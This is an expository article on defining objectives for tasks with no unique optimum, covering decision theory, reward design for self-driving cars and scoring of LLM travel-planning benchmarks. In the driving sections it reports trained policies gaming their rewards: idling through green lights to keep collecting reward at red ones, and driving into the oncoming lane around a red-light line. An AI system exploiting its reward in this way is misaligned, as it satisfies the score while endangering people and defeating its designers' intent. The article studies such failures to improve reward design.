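# Specifying objectives for open-ended real-world tasks that have no unique optimum

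## What an optimum is, and why a task may lack one

Most methods in artificial intelligence (AI) work by maximising or minimising a score. A route planner finds the shortest path. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program's behaviour by trial and error to increase its total numerical reward. Someone has to define the score before the method can start, and this is hard for many ordinary tasks. People can drive across a city, plan a holiday or write an essay well in many different ways, and they have no agreed way to decide which good result is best. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from early AI research and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires).

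### Objectives, orderings and optima

An *objective* is the standard by which outcomes count as better or worse. It can be a number, such as the length of a route in kilometres, or only an *ordering*, a set of comparisons of the form "this outcome is at least as good as that one". An *optimum* is an option at least as good as every other available option.

The task of finding the shortest path between two junctions on a road map has an optimum. The objective is total length, so any two routes can be compared. The map contains finitely many routes that visit no junction twice, and standard algorithms return a route that is provably the shortest. Chess is nearly as clear-cut, since the rules determine who has won, but *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) points out that a model with only two outcomes leaves out draws and the importance of one game within a longer match.

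Now take a traveller who is choosing between three trips.

| Trip | Cost | Days away |
|---|---|---|
| A | £300 | 4 |
| B | £450 | 5 |
| C | £600 | 7 |

Suppose the traveller wants to pay less and stay longer, and has decided nothing else. The table then has no optimum, because every trip is worse than some other trip on price or length. All three trips are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other trip is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A 6-day trip for £650 would not be Pareto-efficient, because C is both cheaper and longer. Pareto efficiency rules out options like that but does not rank the ones that remain.

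Wellman and Doyle reached a similar result for goals, the conditions that AI planning programs try to make true. From a list of goals alone, a planner can rank one outcome at least as high as a second only if the first meets every goal that the second meets and the two are alike in everything the goals leave out. Such a list does not always determine a unique choice. Their example is a hungry monkey with the single goal of having bananas. Outcomes that meet the goal still differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got and whether it slipped on a peel. To get a unique choice, the designer has to specify how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another.

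The usual way of adding this is a *weighted sum*, a single score made by multiplying each measured quantity by a weight and adding the results. If a day away is worth *v* pounds to the traveller, a trip's score is *v* times the number of days, minus the cost. Trip A then scores 4*v* − 300 and trip C scores 7*v* − 600. The scores are equal at *v* = 100, with A ahead below that value and C ahead above it. At £80 a day, A scores 20 and C scores −40; at £150 a day, A scores 300 and C scores 450. Ranking A against C therefore requires a value for *v*, which can't be worked out from the table.

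### From preferences to one number

A weighted sum starts from a weight that somebody picked. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern went the other way in 1944: they started from a person's preferences and derived the number. Their theorem concerns preferences over gambles, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms, given here in plain words after the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015):

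- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- *Continuity*: if Y lies between X and Z in the ordering, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence*: if Y is at least as good as X, the order stays the same when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing.

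A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving a number to each outcome, such that she always ranks gambles by their expected value of *u*:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that gamble $L$ leads to outcome $O_k$. The encyclopedia's example is a choice of holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, and the preferences determine everything else. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves, in a form a computer can check, that these numbers exist and are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

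The theorem takes preferences as given. The figure of 3/4 came from the person choosing the holiday, and another person might have given a different one. A designer who does not know what a day away is worth therefore cannot use the theorem to find out. The encyclopedia calls this kind of theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

The theorem also does not put two people on a common scale. Two travellers can both rank the cities in the order above and both name 3/4, even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other dislikes all the cities but dislikes Cardiff least. Adding their numbers requires a further assumption about how the scales compare.

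Philosophers and economists also dispute the axioms. The case for transitivity is the strongest. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, should be willing to trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. She then has A again but less money. If every preference in such a cycle is strict, no option in it is an optimum, because she prefers another option to each one.

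In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a well-known counterexample to independence. In the encyclopedia's version, one of 100 tickets is drawn. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and the rest pay $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing instead of $2,400 in both options, many of the same people prefer the option with the $2,500 prizes. By independence, making the same change to both options should not affect the preference, and no function *u* over the money prizes fits both choices. One reply is that people feel regret at missing a sure $2,400, and that the description of the outcome should include the regret. This removes the violation, but almost any violation could be removed the same way, so the axiom would rule out very little.

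Completeness is the axiom that matters most for tasks with no agreed best result, and many philosophers do not regard it as a requirement of rationality.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Two papers from 1973 raised the question in roughly its present form. In one of them, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973), an economist and one of the founders of AI, asked whether computers could handle problems without a clear definition. Herbert Simon listed six marks of a well-structured problem, starting with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. The others concern whether one can represent the possible states, the moves and the relevant knowledge in advance, whether the representation matches the laws of nature, and whether all this takes a practical amount of computation. Designing a house fails nearly all of these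 tests. The client gives a budget and perhaps a number of rooms, and most of the requirements come up only as the architect works. Simon drew no sharp line between the two kinds of problem. He thought most problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured when somebody prepares them for a problem solver. He was also optimistic that existing AI techniques would extend to ill-structured problems, because at any moment an architect is working on some small part, such as the heating, that is well structured. His argument is about how to search for a design, but the requirements still come from the architect's memory, the reference books and the client.

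In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) held that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications. They called such problems "wicked", as opposed to "tame", and listed ten characteristics of them. The term spread to subjects from software design to climate change, and it has drawn heavy criticism. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept altogether. Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, find the ten characteristics so vague that on one reading every societal problem is wicked and on another almost none is. They add that Rittel and Webber underrated social science, and cite the field experiments on poverty for which Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared a Nobel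 prize in 2019. These objections to the label seem right, but they don't refute the narrower point about optimal solutions. A researcher can use a field experiment to measure what a policy does to poverty, but not to settle how much poverty should count against other aims.

### Four obstacles

*Beyond 'wicked problems'* (TNO Vector, 2026) argues that calling a problem wicked signals that it is difficult without explaining why, and that it is better to profile the separate forms of complexity in it. One can do the same for a missing optimum. If there are finitely many options and somebody has a complete and transitive ordering of them, at least one option is an optimum. So when a task has no usable optimum, there is a specific reason, and there are four main possibilities.

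Often nobody has settled the criteria. *Defining a Solution*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a delivery robot told to take all the trash to the garbage can. The robot could guarantee success by taking everything in the building, which no user wants. The instruction is incomplete, and the designer cannot complete it arbitrarily. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. One could judge it by whether its actions guarantee a goal, whether they maximise some function of their effects, or whether they probably reach a goal while almost certainly avoiding disaster. Choosing among these standards is part of specifying the problem and must happen before a planning algorithm can run. The same problem arises when people disagree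 about the criteria. If one traveller values a day at £80 and her companion values it at £150, she should take trip A and he should take trip C. Each has an optimum, but the couple has none until they agree on how to combine their views.

A single person who has thought hard about the criteria may still have an incomplete ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is doubtful that everyone must consider one better or the two exactly equal. Philosophers call options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Some economists avoid the difficulty by defining preference as whatever a person chooses. This guarantees completeness, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But the ordering then records behaviour, so a designer who copies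 it into a score will treat an arbitrary pick as a judgment that one option was better.

The set of options can also cause problems. There is no largest number below 1, because for every candidate there is a larger one. Similarly, if someone could always build a slightly better result, a task has no optimum even under a complete ordering. Simon's architect faces a related difficulty. Any list of possible houses would have to cover domes, A-frames and cantilevers, in wood, reinforced concrete, camel's hides or ice, and a new alternative could still turn up late in the work. A best house might exist, but the architect cannot infer that the best design drawn so far is the best one available. Standard decision theory takes the set of possible outcomes as given. The encyclopedia treats people's unawareness of some outcomes as a challenge to every existing theory of how one ought to choose.

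Finally, an optimum may exist but be too hard to find. Simon observed that the "best move" in chess is well defined in principle, but in practice a program has to maximise an approximate evaluation of the position, and the move with the highest evaluation may be far from the move that wins. Chess programs now beat the best human players, but they still rely on approximate evaluations. Checking a solution can be as hard as finding one. An architect tests a design on drawings and models, which predict the real building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody foresaw that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

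More computing power, a better search method, or settling for an approximate answer can help with this last obstacle but does little for the others. The textbook's example of an approximate answer is a robot's route that need only be within 10% of the shortest distance. For some tasks, though, finding an answer with such a guarantee is as hard as finding the optimum. The guarantee also makes sense only if there is a best answer and a way to measure how far other answers fall short of it. *Satisficing*, which means accepting an option that meets a set level on what matters, does not require a best option.

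Having several equally good optima is different from having none, and it is harmless. If two routes are both 12 kilometres long and no other is shorter, each is an optimum, and a program can return either without loss. Similarly, in the table of trips, trips A and C both score 100 for a traveller who values a day at exactly £100, so she can toss a coin between them. A traveller who has no value for a day has not yet compared the two trips, so she has no basis for calling them equal.

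## Reward functions for self-driving cars

Nobody has settled the criteria for good driving, but an engineer who wants to train a car by reinforcement learning has to write a score anyway. The score takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step of the car's behaviour: a little for each metre gained along the route, say, and a large negative number for a collision. Training then adjusts the car's *policy*, the rule for what it does in each situation, to make the expected total as large as possible. For one *trajectory* $\tau$, meaning one particular drive from start to finish, the total is

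$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the car does in it, and $R$ is the reward function. Because $G$ is a number, it ranks any two drives, including pairs that the engineer never thought about. A traveller can leave two trips uncompared, but a designer who uses a reward function cannot.

### What the score would have to cover

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains why a reward function for driving is hard to write. The quality of a drive depends on progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. It also depends on how the drive affects pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, road budgets and the climate. The designer has to find a measure for each attribute and combine the measures into one number.

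Even progress along a route is hard to reward well. Suppose the car's reward is the fraction of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway then averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather commute with the car that cancels. How bad it is to stop halfway also depends on the purpose of the trip. A passenger going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car is unlikely to know which.

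Breaking the law is even harder to score, because the penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. These penalties also leave out the harm an offence does to other people. Comfort depends on more than safety, since a passenger can be frightened when the car brakes later than she would have, even if it was never in danger. Asking her to rate every ride would be a nuisance, and her ratings might be unreliable.

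People also disagree about the weights. Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents have a stake in how a car drives, and driving customs vary by region. Knox and colleagues conclude that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the local context as an input.

Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure which of two reward functions better fits the stakeholders' interests. As far as they could tell, designers train a policy on each function and judge the results by watching the policies drive. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) looked for a general validation method and found only the manual checks from Knox and colleagues' 2021 paper, which they thought hard to carry out in a domain as complex as driving.

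### The review of 2021

Knox and colleagues presented those checks alongside a survey of 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function and the other settings that define the problem, so they wrote to the authors for missing details.

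In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of measuring the results of the drive. This is called *reward shaping*. The functions rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, not changing lanes, or steering straight. Designers do this because important outcomes, such as whether the car arrived, are known only at the end of a drive, and a program learns faster from frequent feedback. But it is easy to think of situations where each of these behaviours is wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

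Shaping need not distort the ranking of policies. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hints safely. The designer gives each situation a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and at each step pays the car the change in potential. If one ignores discounting (counting later rewards for less), the payments over a whole drive cancel and leave

$$\sum_t \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

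If every final situation has the same potential, this sum is the same for all drives from a given start, so the hints cannot change which drive scores best. A car that gets a bonus for moving towards the lane centre loses that bonus when it moves away. Eight of the 10 closely studied papers used shaping, but only two of the eight acknowledged doing so. None of the eight separated the hints from the underlying reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

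Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the total reward in both cases for nine of the 10 papers, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed scored higher. For example, if a reward function gives 50 points for completing half the route and deducts 10 for a collision, the car that crashes scores 40 and the parked car scores zero.

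Eight teams explained how they designed their reward functions. Each wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched the result, and changed the weights or terms until the car drove satisfactorily. Weights tuned this way may suit only the situations, algorithm and length of training used during tuning. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when the designer is tuning a separate set of hints, or when watching the car has changed her mind about what good driving is.

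The sample is small, and one of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where ordinary road safety isn't expected. The later review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes similar practices. Most of the papers it covers add up their reward terms. Many of these use no weights, and most of the others set the weights by hand. Nine of the papers leave out comfort. A common safety term gives the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The two reviews share several papers, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

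### The indifference test

Two of the nine functions ranked the parked car above the crash. To calculate how much crash risk these two functions make acceptable, Knox and colleagues used the continuity axiom, which also gave the holidaymaker's figure of 3/4 for Bangkok. Both functions rank staying parked between a successful trip and a crash, so driving and staying parked are equally good at some probability $p$ of success and $1-p$ of a crash.

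Suppose a successful trip of 10 km scores +10, a parked car scores 0, and a drive that crashes halfway scores −5 in total. The two options are equal when

$$0 = 10p - 5(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A policy that crashes twice for every successful trip scores the same as a car that never leaves its parking space. Two crashed trips of 5 km each and one successful trip of 10 km add up to 20 km, or one crash per 10 km. Any safer policy scores better than staying parked.

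More generally, if the drive that crashes scores $-C$, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the car makes $C/10$ successful trips per crash, or one crash per $C + 5$ kilometres. Raising $C$ to 100 moves this break-even point to one crash per 105 km. If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash, $C$ has to be about a million, against a reward of 10 for arriving. Few people would reach a ratio like that by tuning weights until the car's driving looks right.

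Under all nine reward functions, even the most cautious, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues made a rough estimate of the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, all nine functions would still score driving above parking for a policy that crashed more often than the teenager.

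One objection to a huge penalty for crashing is that an untrained program crashes constantly, so it will learn to stand still and never practice driving. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives passably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

The test gives the crash rate at which parking becomes the better option, but a trained policy may crash far less often, since even a small penalty is worth avoiding when doing so loses no other reward. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely lowers the rest of the score. Suppose that, under the +10 and −5 scores, driving more slowly cuts the chance of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 but reduces the score for arriving from 10 to 9.9. The faster drive has an expected score of 9.985 and the slower one 9.900, so training favours the faster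 drive. If a crash scores minus one million instead, the slower drive's expected score is higher by about 990.

### Why harder optimisation can make things worse

A badly weighted score may do little harm while the car is still learning. At that stage, a car that keeps closer to the middle of its lane also hits fewer things, so its score and its driving improve together. Once the car steers well, it can raise its score further only in ways that don't improve its driving, such as refusing to move over for a cyclist. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

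Any term in the reward can conflict with safety. For example, a car rewarded for saving fuel may accelerate too gently to escape a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that trading some fuel economy for safety, or the reverse, can still improve the drive overall, because people care about fuel and the reward can weight it correctly. They don't see the same benefit in giving up safety to stay centered in the lane, because people don't value lane position for its own sake.

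A reward function that weights its attributes correctly can still fail if it omits others that matter. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, and a reward function that includes only $J < L$ of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point one attribute can increase only at the expense of another. A program that keeps raising its score will therefore keep taking resources from the omitted attributes until they reach their lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which this makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the designer left out.

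The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The omitted attributes must be able to fall very far, and a large enough loss in one of them must outweigh any gain that the freed resources can produce elsewhere. The optimisation must also continue indefinitely on a reward that nobody revises. Driving fits the model in part. If the score counts arrival time but not comfort, the car can save seconds by accelerating and braking hard, but its tyres and engine limit how uncomfortable the ride can get. Some omitted attributes also improve along with the ones in the score, as when a penalty for fuel use makes the ride smoother. The result therefore gives reason to worry that an omitted attribute will get worse, but it doesn't show how much worse it would get in a real car. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can update the reward as things change does better, which supports some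 of the revising that the driving teams did.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) describes a loophole in the Roach system's reward, which is widely used for simulated driving. Part of the reward is for travelling at the ideal speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a waiting car receives this reward continuously. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator have long red phases and short green ones, and some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. With more training, the policies in many runs eventually stopped doing this, although the finished policies still slowed down when approaching green lights.

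### Better rewards, or rewards learned from people

A good reward function may still be possible, because the faults in the review belong to particular functions and engineers can correct them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights between kilometres, minutes and injuries. Some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of a death costs $11.60. Somebody still has to decide whose willingness to pay sets the other prices, such as the price of frightening a pedestrian.

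The alternative is to learn the reward from people, either by inferring it from recordings of their driving or by asking them which of two drives is better. Most traditional methods learn only the weights of attributes the designer has listed, so they miss any attribute the designer forgot. A neural network can learn a reward without such a list. The result is still hard to check, because measuring the error in a learned reward function requires knowing the correct one. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their own checks to learned rewards too. One of these checks, comparing a crash with a parked car, does not require knowing the complete function.

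### Simple rewards at scale

Jaeger and colleagues took up the criticism of shaping directly. Their reward for driving, called CaRL like the paper, pays for one thing, the percentage of the route completed:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_t^{(i)} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the share of the route covered in step $t$. Each factor $p_t^{(i)}$ is normally 1 and drops below 1 while the car commits a minor infraction such as speeding, which reduces the reward for the distance covered during the infraction. A collision or another major infraction ends the drive, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route. $T$ is an additional penalty applied when the drive ends, equal to 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a route is at most 100, so a car can't collect unlimited reward by waiting at traffic lights.

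Training on this reward also scaled better in tests, all of which were run in simulation. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the amount of experience used for each update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 under the Roach reward but rose from 21 to 38 under the new one. With 300 million samples, the score under the new reward reached 64, higher than that of any other learned planner in the comparison. A planner that had hand-written rules and inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

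The formula still fails the 2021 check. A car that covers half the route cleanly and then crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. The parked car scores higher only if the crash comes within the first 1% of the route. A crash also loses fewer points as the car nears its destination. A collision after 99% of the route leaves a score of 98, compared with 100 for a perfect drive. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty $T$ small so that, early in training, the program isn't punished for starting to drive. The long-standing concern is that such punishment teaches a car to stand still. They do not raise the penalty later in training.

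They also designed the reward so that the policy that maximises it also maximises CARLA's own driving score. This is a sound way to win a benchmark, but it leaves the definition of good driving to whoever wrote the benchmark. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy on three leading benchmarks and found their definitions of good driving "distinct and sometimes contradictory". In CARLA, running a red light is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, the scoring ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running the light can raise the score.

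### Varying the weights

The policy in that test came from Gigaflow, a simulator in which up to 150 road users share a map. One neural network drives them all, so it learns by *self-play*, or dealing with copies of itself. The reward combines familiar terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew the weights on these terms at random for each road user, rather than fixing them, and gave them to the network as an input. Some simulated drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Once the network has trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, the user can choose a driving style by setting the weights, with no further training.

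The policy beat the previous best on all three benchmarks without training on any of their data. When the reward weights put safety first for every car, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and one study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found a crash every 24,800 km. These figures are not directly comparable, because the simulated cars met only copies of the same careful policy and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues largely left out the problem of seeing the road. The result was still a large advance, since the best reinforcement-learning drivers until then crashed far more often per kilometre than people do, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), from the same month.

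Randomising the reward weights during training removes the need to guess the right ones beforehand. Someone still has to choose the weights before the car is deployed, and this is easier only because they can try several settings and watch the results. They also can't set a weight for something the reward doesn't measure.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, encountered that limit when they applied Gigaflow's approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a car. In their simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and crossing it incurs a penalty. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line. Most of the others occurred because their simulator and CARLA have different rules for cars already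 past the line when the light changes.

Sisask and colleagues gave no reward for yielding at stop lines or to pedestrians, and the car yielded inconsistently. In 63 staged encounters at junctions and roundabouts there were no collisions, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in one case. At crossings, the car stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, and Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what they believe was a similar reward. More training might therefore fix some of this. A better reward might too, but they report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line.

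Their logs are also relevant to the indifference test. Each simulated driver was given a weight between 0 and 1 for the penalty for hitting the edge of the road. Drivers with very low weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference, presumably because drivers gain little by hitting the edge. A rough weight is good enough for faults like that. At the strictest setting, the penalty for hitting another vehicle at 36 km/h was 2 points, the same as the reward for eight waypoints, which lie about five seconds apart. The car also loses the rest of its drive, but a penalty on this scale is far from a ratio of 100,000 to 1.

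### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward and consider such tuning laborious and brittle. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both this paper and the Gigaflow paper. The 2026 paper uses a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This does not directly reward driving forwards or on the correct side of the road. To add these conventions, the researchers train a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then run self-play with an added penalty for departing from what that network would do. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger imitation model for a similar purpose.

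In tests among recorded human traffic, the car had an at-fault collision in 0.7% of drives, compared with 2.1% under pure self-play and 1.6% for an imitation-only system with 52 days of data. It left the road in 1.4% of drives, up from 0.6% under pure self-play. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, so the test measures only part of the ability to drive among people.

By the indifference test, this reward permits as much crash risk as the old ones. With +1 for success, 0 for parking and −1 for a crash, driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever the chance of success is above 50%. The trained policy succeeds far more often than that because in most of these scenes it can drive safely without losing any reward. The 2025 and 2026 papers therefore weaken an inference from the 2021 review, that a lenient reward must produce a dangerous driver. None of them provides a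 reward that weighs a small risk of injury against a minute's delay as people would, or a general method for showing that one reward function is better than another.

A car trained by imitation also picks up the habits of the drivers it imitates. The recordings come from several American cities, so a car for Tartu would presumably need half an hour of local recordings. *SHRED* (2026), one of the newest systems, uses no demonstrations. It trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with a separate reward that its designers must write for each type.

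## Scoring travel itineraries

Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not crash, so a driving score can treat a crash as a failure. A holiday plan can also fail outright, for example by sending the traveller to a museum on a day it is closed. But many plans avoid such mistakes and still offer very different trips. Since 2024, researchers have used trip planning to test large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each *benchmark*, or standard set of test tasks, needs a definition of a successful plan.

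### Plans that meet every constraint

*TravelPlanner* (2024) defines a passing plan as one that meets every constraint, including the traveller's demands and rules of common sense. The benchmark has 1,225 requests, which vary in trip length and number of demands. For each request, an agent, meaning an LLM that can use other programs, looks up travel information in six databases and writes a plan covering several days.

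Early agents nearly always failed. *TREK* (2026), a more recent benchmark, reports that one built on GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the time. Even when researchers supplied the travel information, so that the models only had to plan, the pass rate was 4.4%, according to *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). In 2025 Yilun Hao and colleagues raised the pass rate to 97%, also according to *TripScore*, by adding a *solver*, a program that searches systematically for a plan meeting a list of formally stated constraints.

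An itinerary can satisfy every constraint and still make a poor trip. Suppose a traveller asks for three days in Rome for under £600. One plan covers the Forum, the Vatican Museums and an evening in Trastevere. Another spends all three days crossing the city between minor museums. Both stay within budget and fit opening hours, so a solver may return either. Wellman and Doyle's example of the monkey has the same problem, because the goal of having bananas doesn't specify how many. *TripTailor*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues, and *TravelEval* (2026) both argue that checking constraints does not measure an itinerary's quality.

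More constraints would narrow the choice, but travellers rarely supply them. Qu and colleagues looked at more than 300,000 requests to a planning service from the travel company Trip.com. Users gave only destinations and a number of days in 39.3% of requests, described the trip in free text in 38.3%, and ticked boxes for detailed preferences in just 22.4%. Two solver-based systems produced a correctly formatted plan for only 12.8% and 1.8% of the free-text requests, because they turned vague wishes into strict requirements that no plan could meet.

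### One score for the whole trip

Qu and colleagues designed TripScore to grade travel plans that pass a program's checks, first for format and then for common sense. To pass the format check, a plan must have the required structure, take every hotel, attraction and train from the supplied data, and match the names and times in that data. To pass the common-sense check, it must include the necessary transport and hotels, and its activities must be in chronological order, in the city where the traveller is that day, within opening hours and not during a flight.

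A plan that passes both checks gets a grade from 0 to 1 on each of seven general qualities, and further grades for how well it fits the traveller's preferences. The total score is

$$R = S_{\text{format}} + S_{\text{common}} + a\,Q + b\,P$$

Here $Q$ is the weighted average of the seven quality grades, and $P$ is the weighted average of the preference grades. The multipliers $a$ and $b$ set how much each average counts. $S_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a pass and −3 for a failure, and $S_{\text{common}}$ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Scoring stops at the first failure, so a badly formatted plan gets −3, a plan that breaks common sense gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a valid plan starts from 2. The score therefore puts format first and common sense second, and quality counts only between valid plans.

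The published weights determine how many points each criterion can add. For requests with preferences from a fixed menu, the figures are:

| Criterion | Most points it can add |
|---|---|
| A sensible amount to do each day | 0.25 |
| Nearby sights grouped together | 0.25 |
| One hotel throughout a stay in a city | 0.18 |
| Good use of the daytime | 0.14 |
| No attraction visited twice | 0.07 |
| Variety of attractions | 0.07 |
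| Famous landmarks | 0.04 |
| Traveller's budget | 0.03 |
| Traveller's preferred pace | 0.03 |
| Traveller's preferred physical effort | 0.03 |
| Traveller's preferred types of attraction | 0.01 |

An LLM grades variety and landmarks, and fixed rules grade the rest. A plan can lose 0.18 points for needless hotel changes but only 0.10 for ignoring all four of the traveller's preferences. For free-text requests, a single criterion for how well the plan does what the user asked replaces those four. It is worth up to 1.40 points, more than the seven general qualities combined. The menu preferences may carry less weight because Qu and colleagues assigned them at random to requests that lacked them.

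The published results aren't fully consistent with these weights. A valid plan for a menu request can score at most 3.1, but one system's valid plans have a reported average of 3.60.

### Fitting the weights to expert judgements

The weights are based on the judgments of 203 travel specialists. Qu and colleagues had three LLMs write plans for 3,000 requests, discarded the invalid plans and were left with 1,468 pairs of itineraries. Three specialists who knew the destination judged each pair. They could choose either plan or answer that neither was satisfactory, and the majority answer became the label. A program then tried many combinations of the 13 weights and kept the one whose scores agreed with the labels most often.

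The fitted score agreed with the experts 60.75% of the time, while random guessing between the two plans would agree at most about half the time. In the revised version of the paper, the fitted score's agreement is 60.29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well without fitted weights. When it marked each itinerary out of 100, it agreed with the experts in 62.35% of cases if ties were excluded and 53.05% if they were counted as errors. When it compared the plans side by side, it agreed in 58.77% of cases.

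### What the experts' disagreement means

The experts often disagreed. Two experts judging the same pair gave the same answer 71.69% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 59.00% of pairs. These figures imply that the experts split two to one on about 38% of pairs and gave three different answers on about 3%.

Some of the disagreement could be noise, where one plan is better but an expert missed it because they were tired or skimmed the details. The experts may also have different tastes. Someone who plans family holidays, for example, may want a slower trip than someone who plans for backpackers. Or there may be no fact about which plan is better, in which case judging more carefully wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

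Qu and colleagues analyse the disagreement as noise. In their model every pair has a right answer. Each expert finds it with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the two wrong answers at random. Two experts then agree with probability

$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

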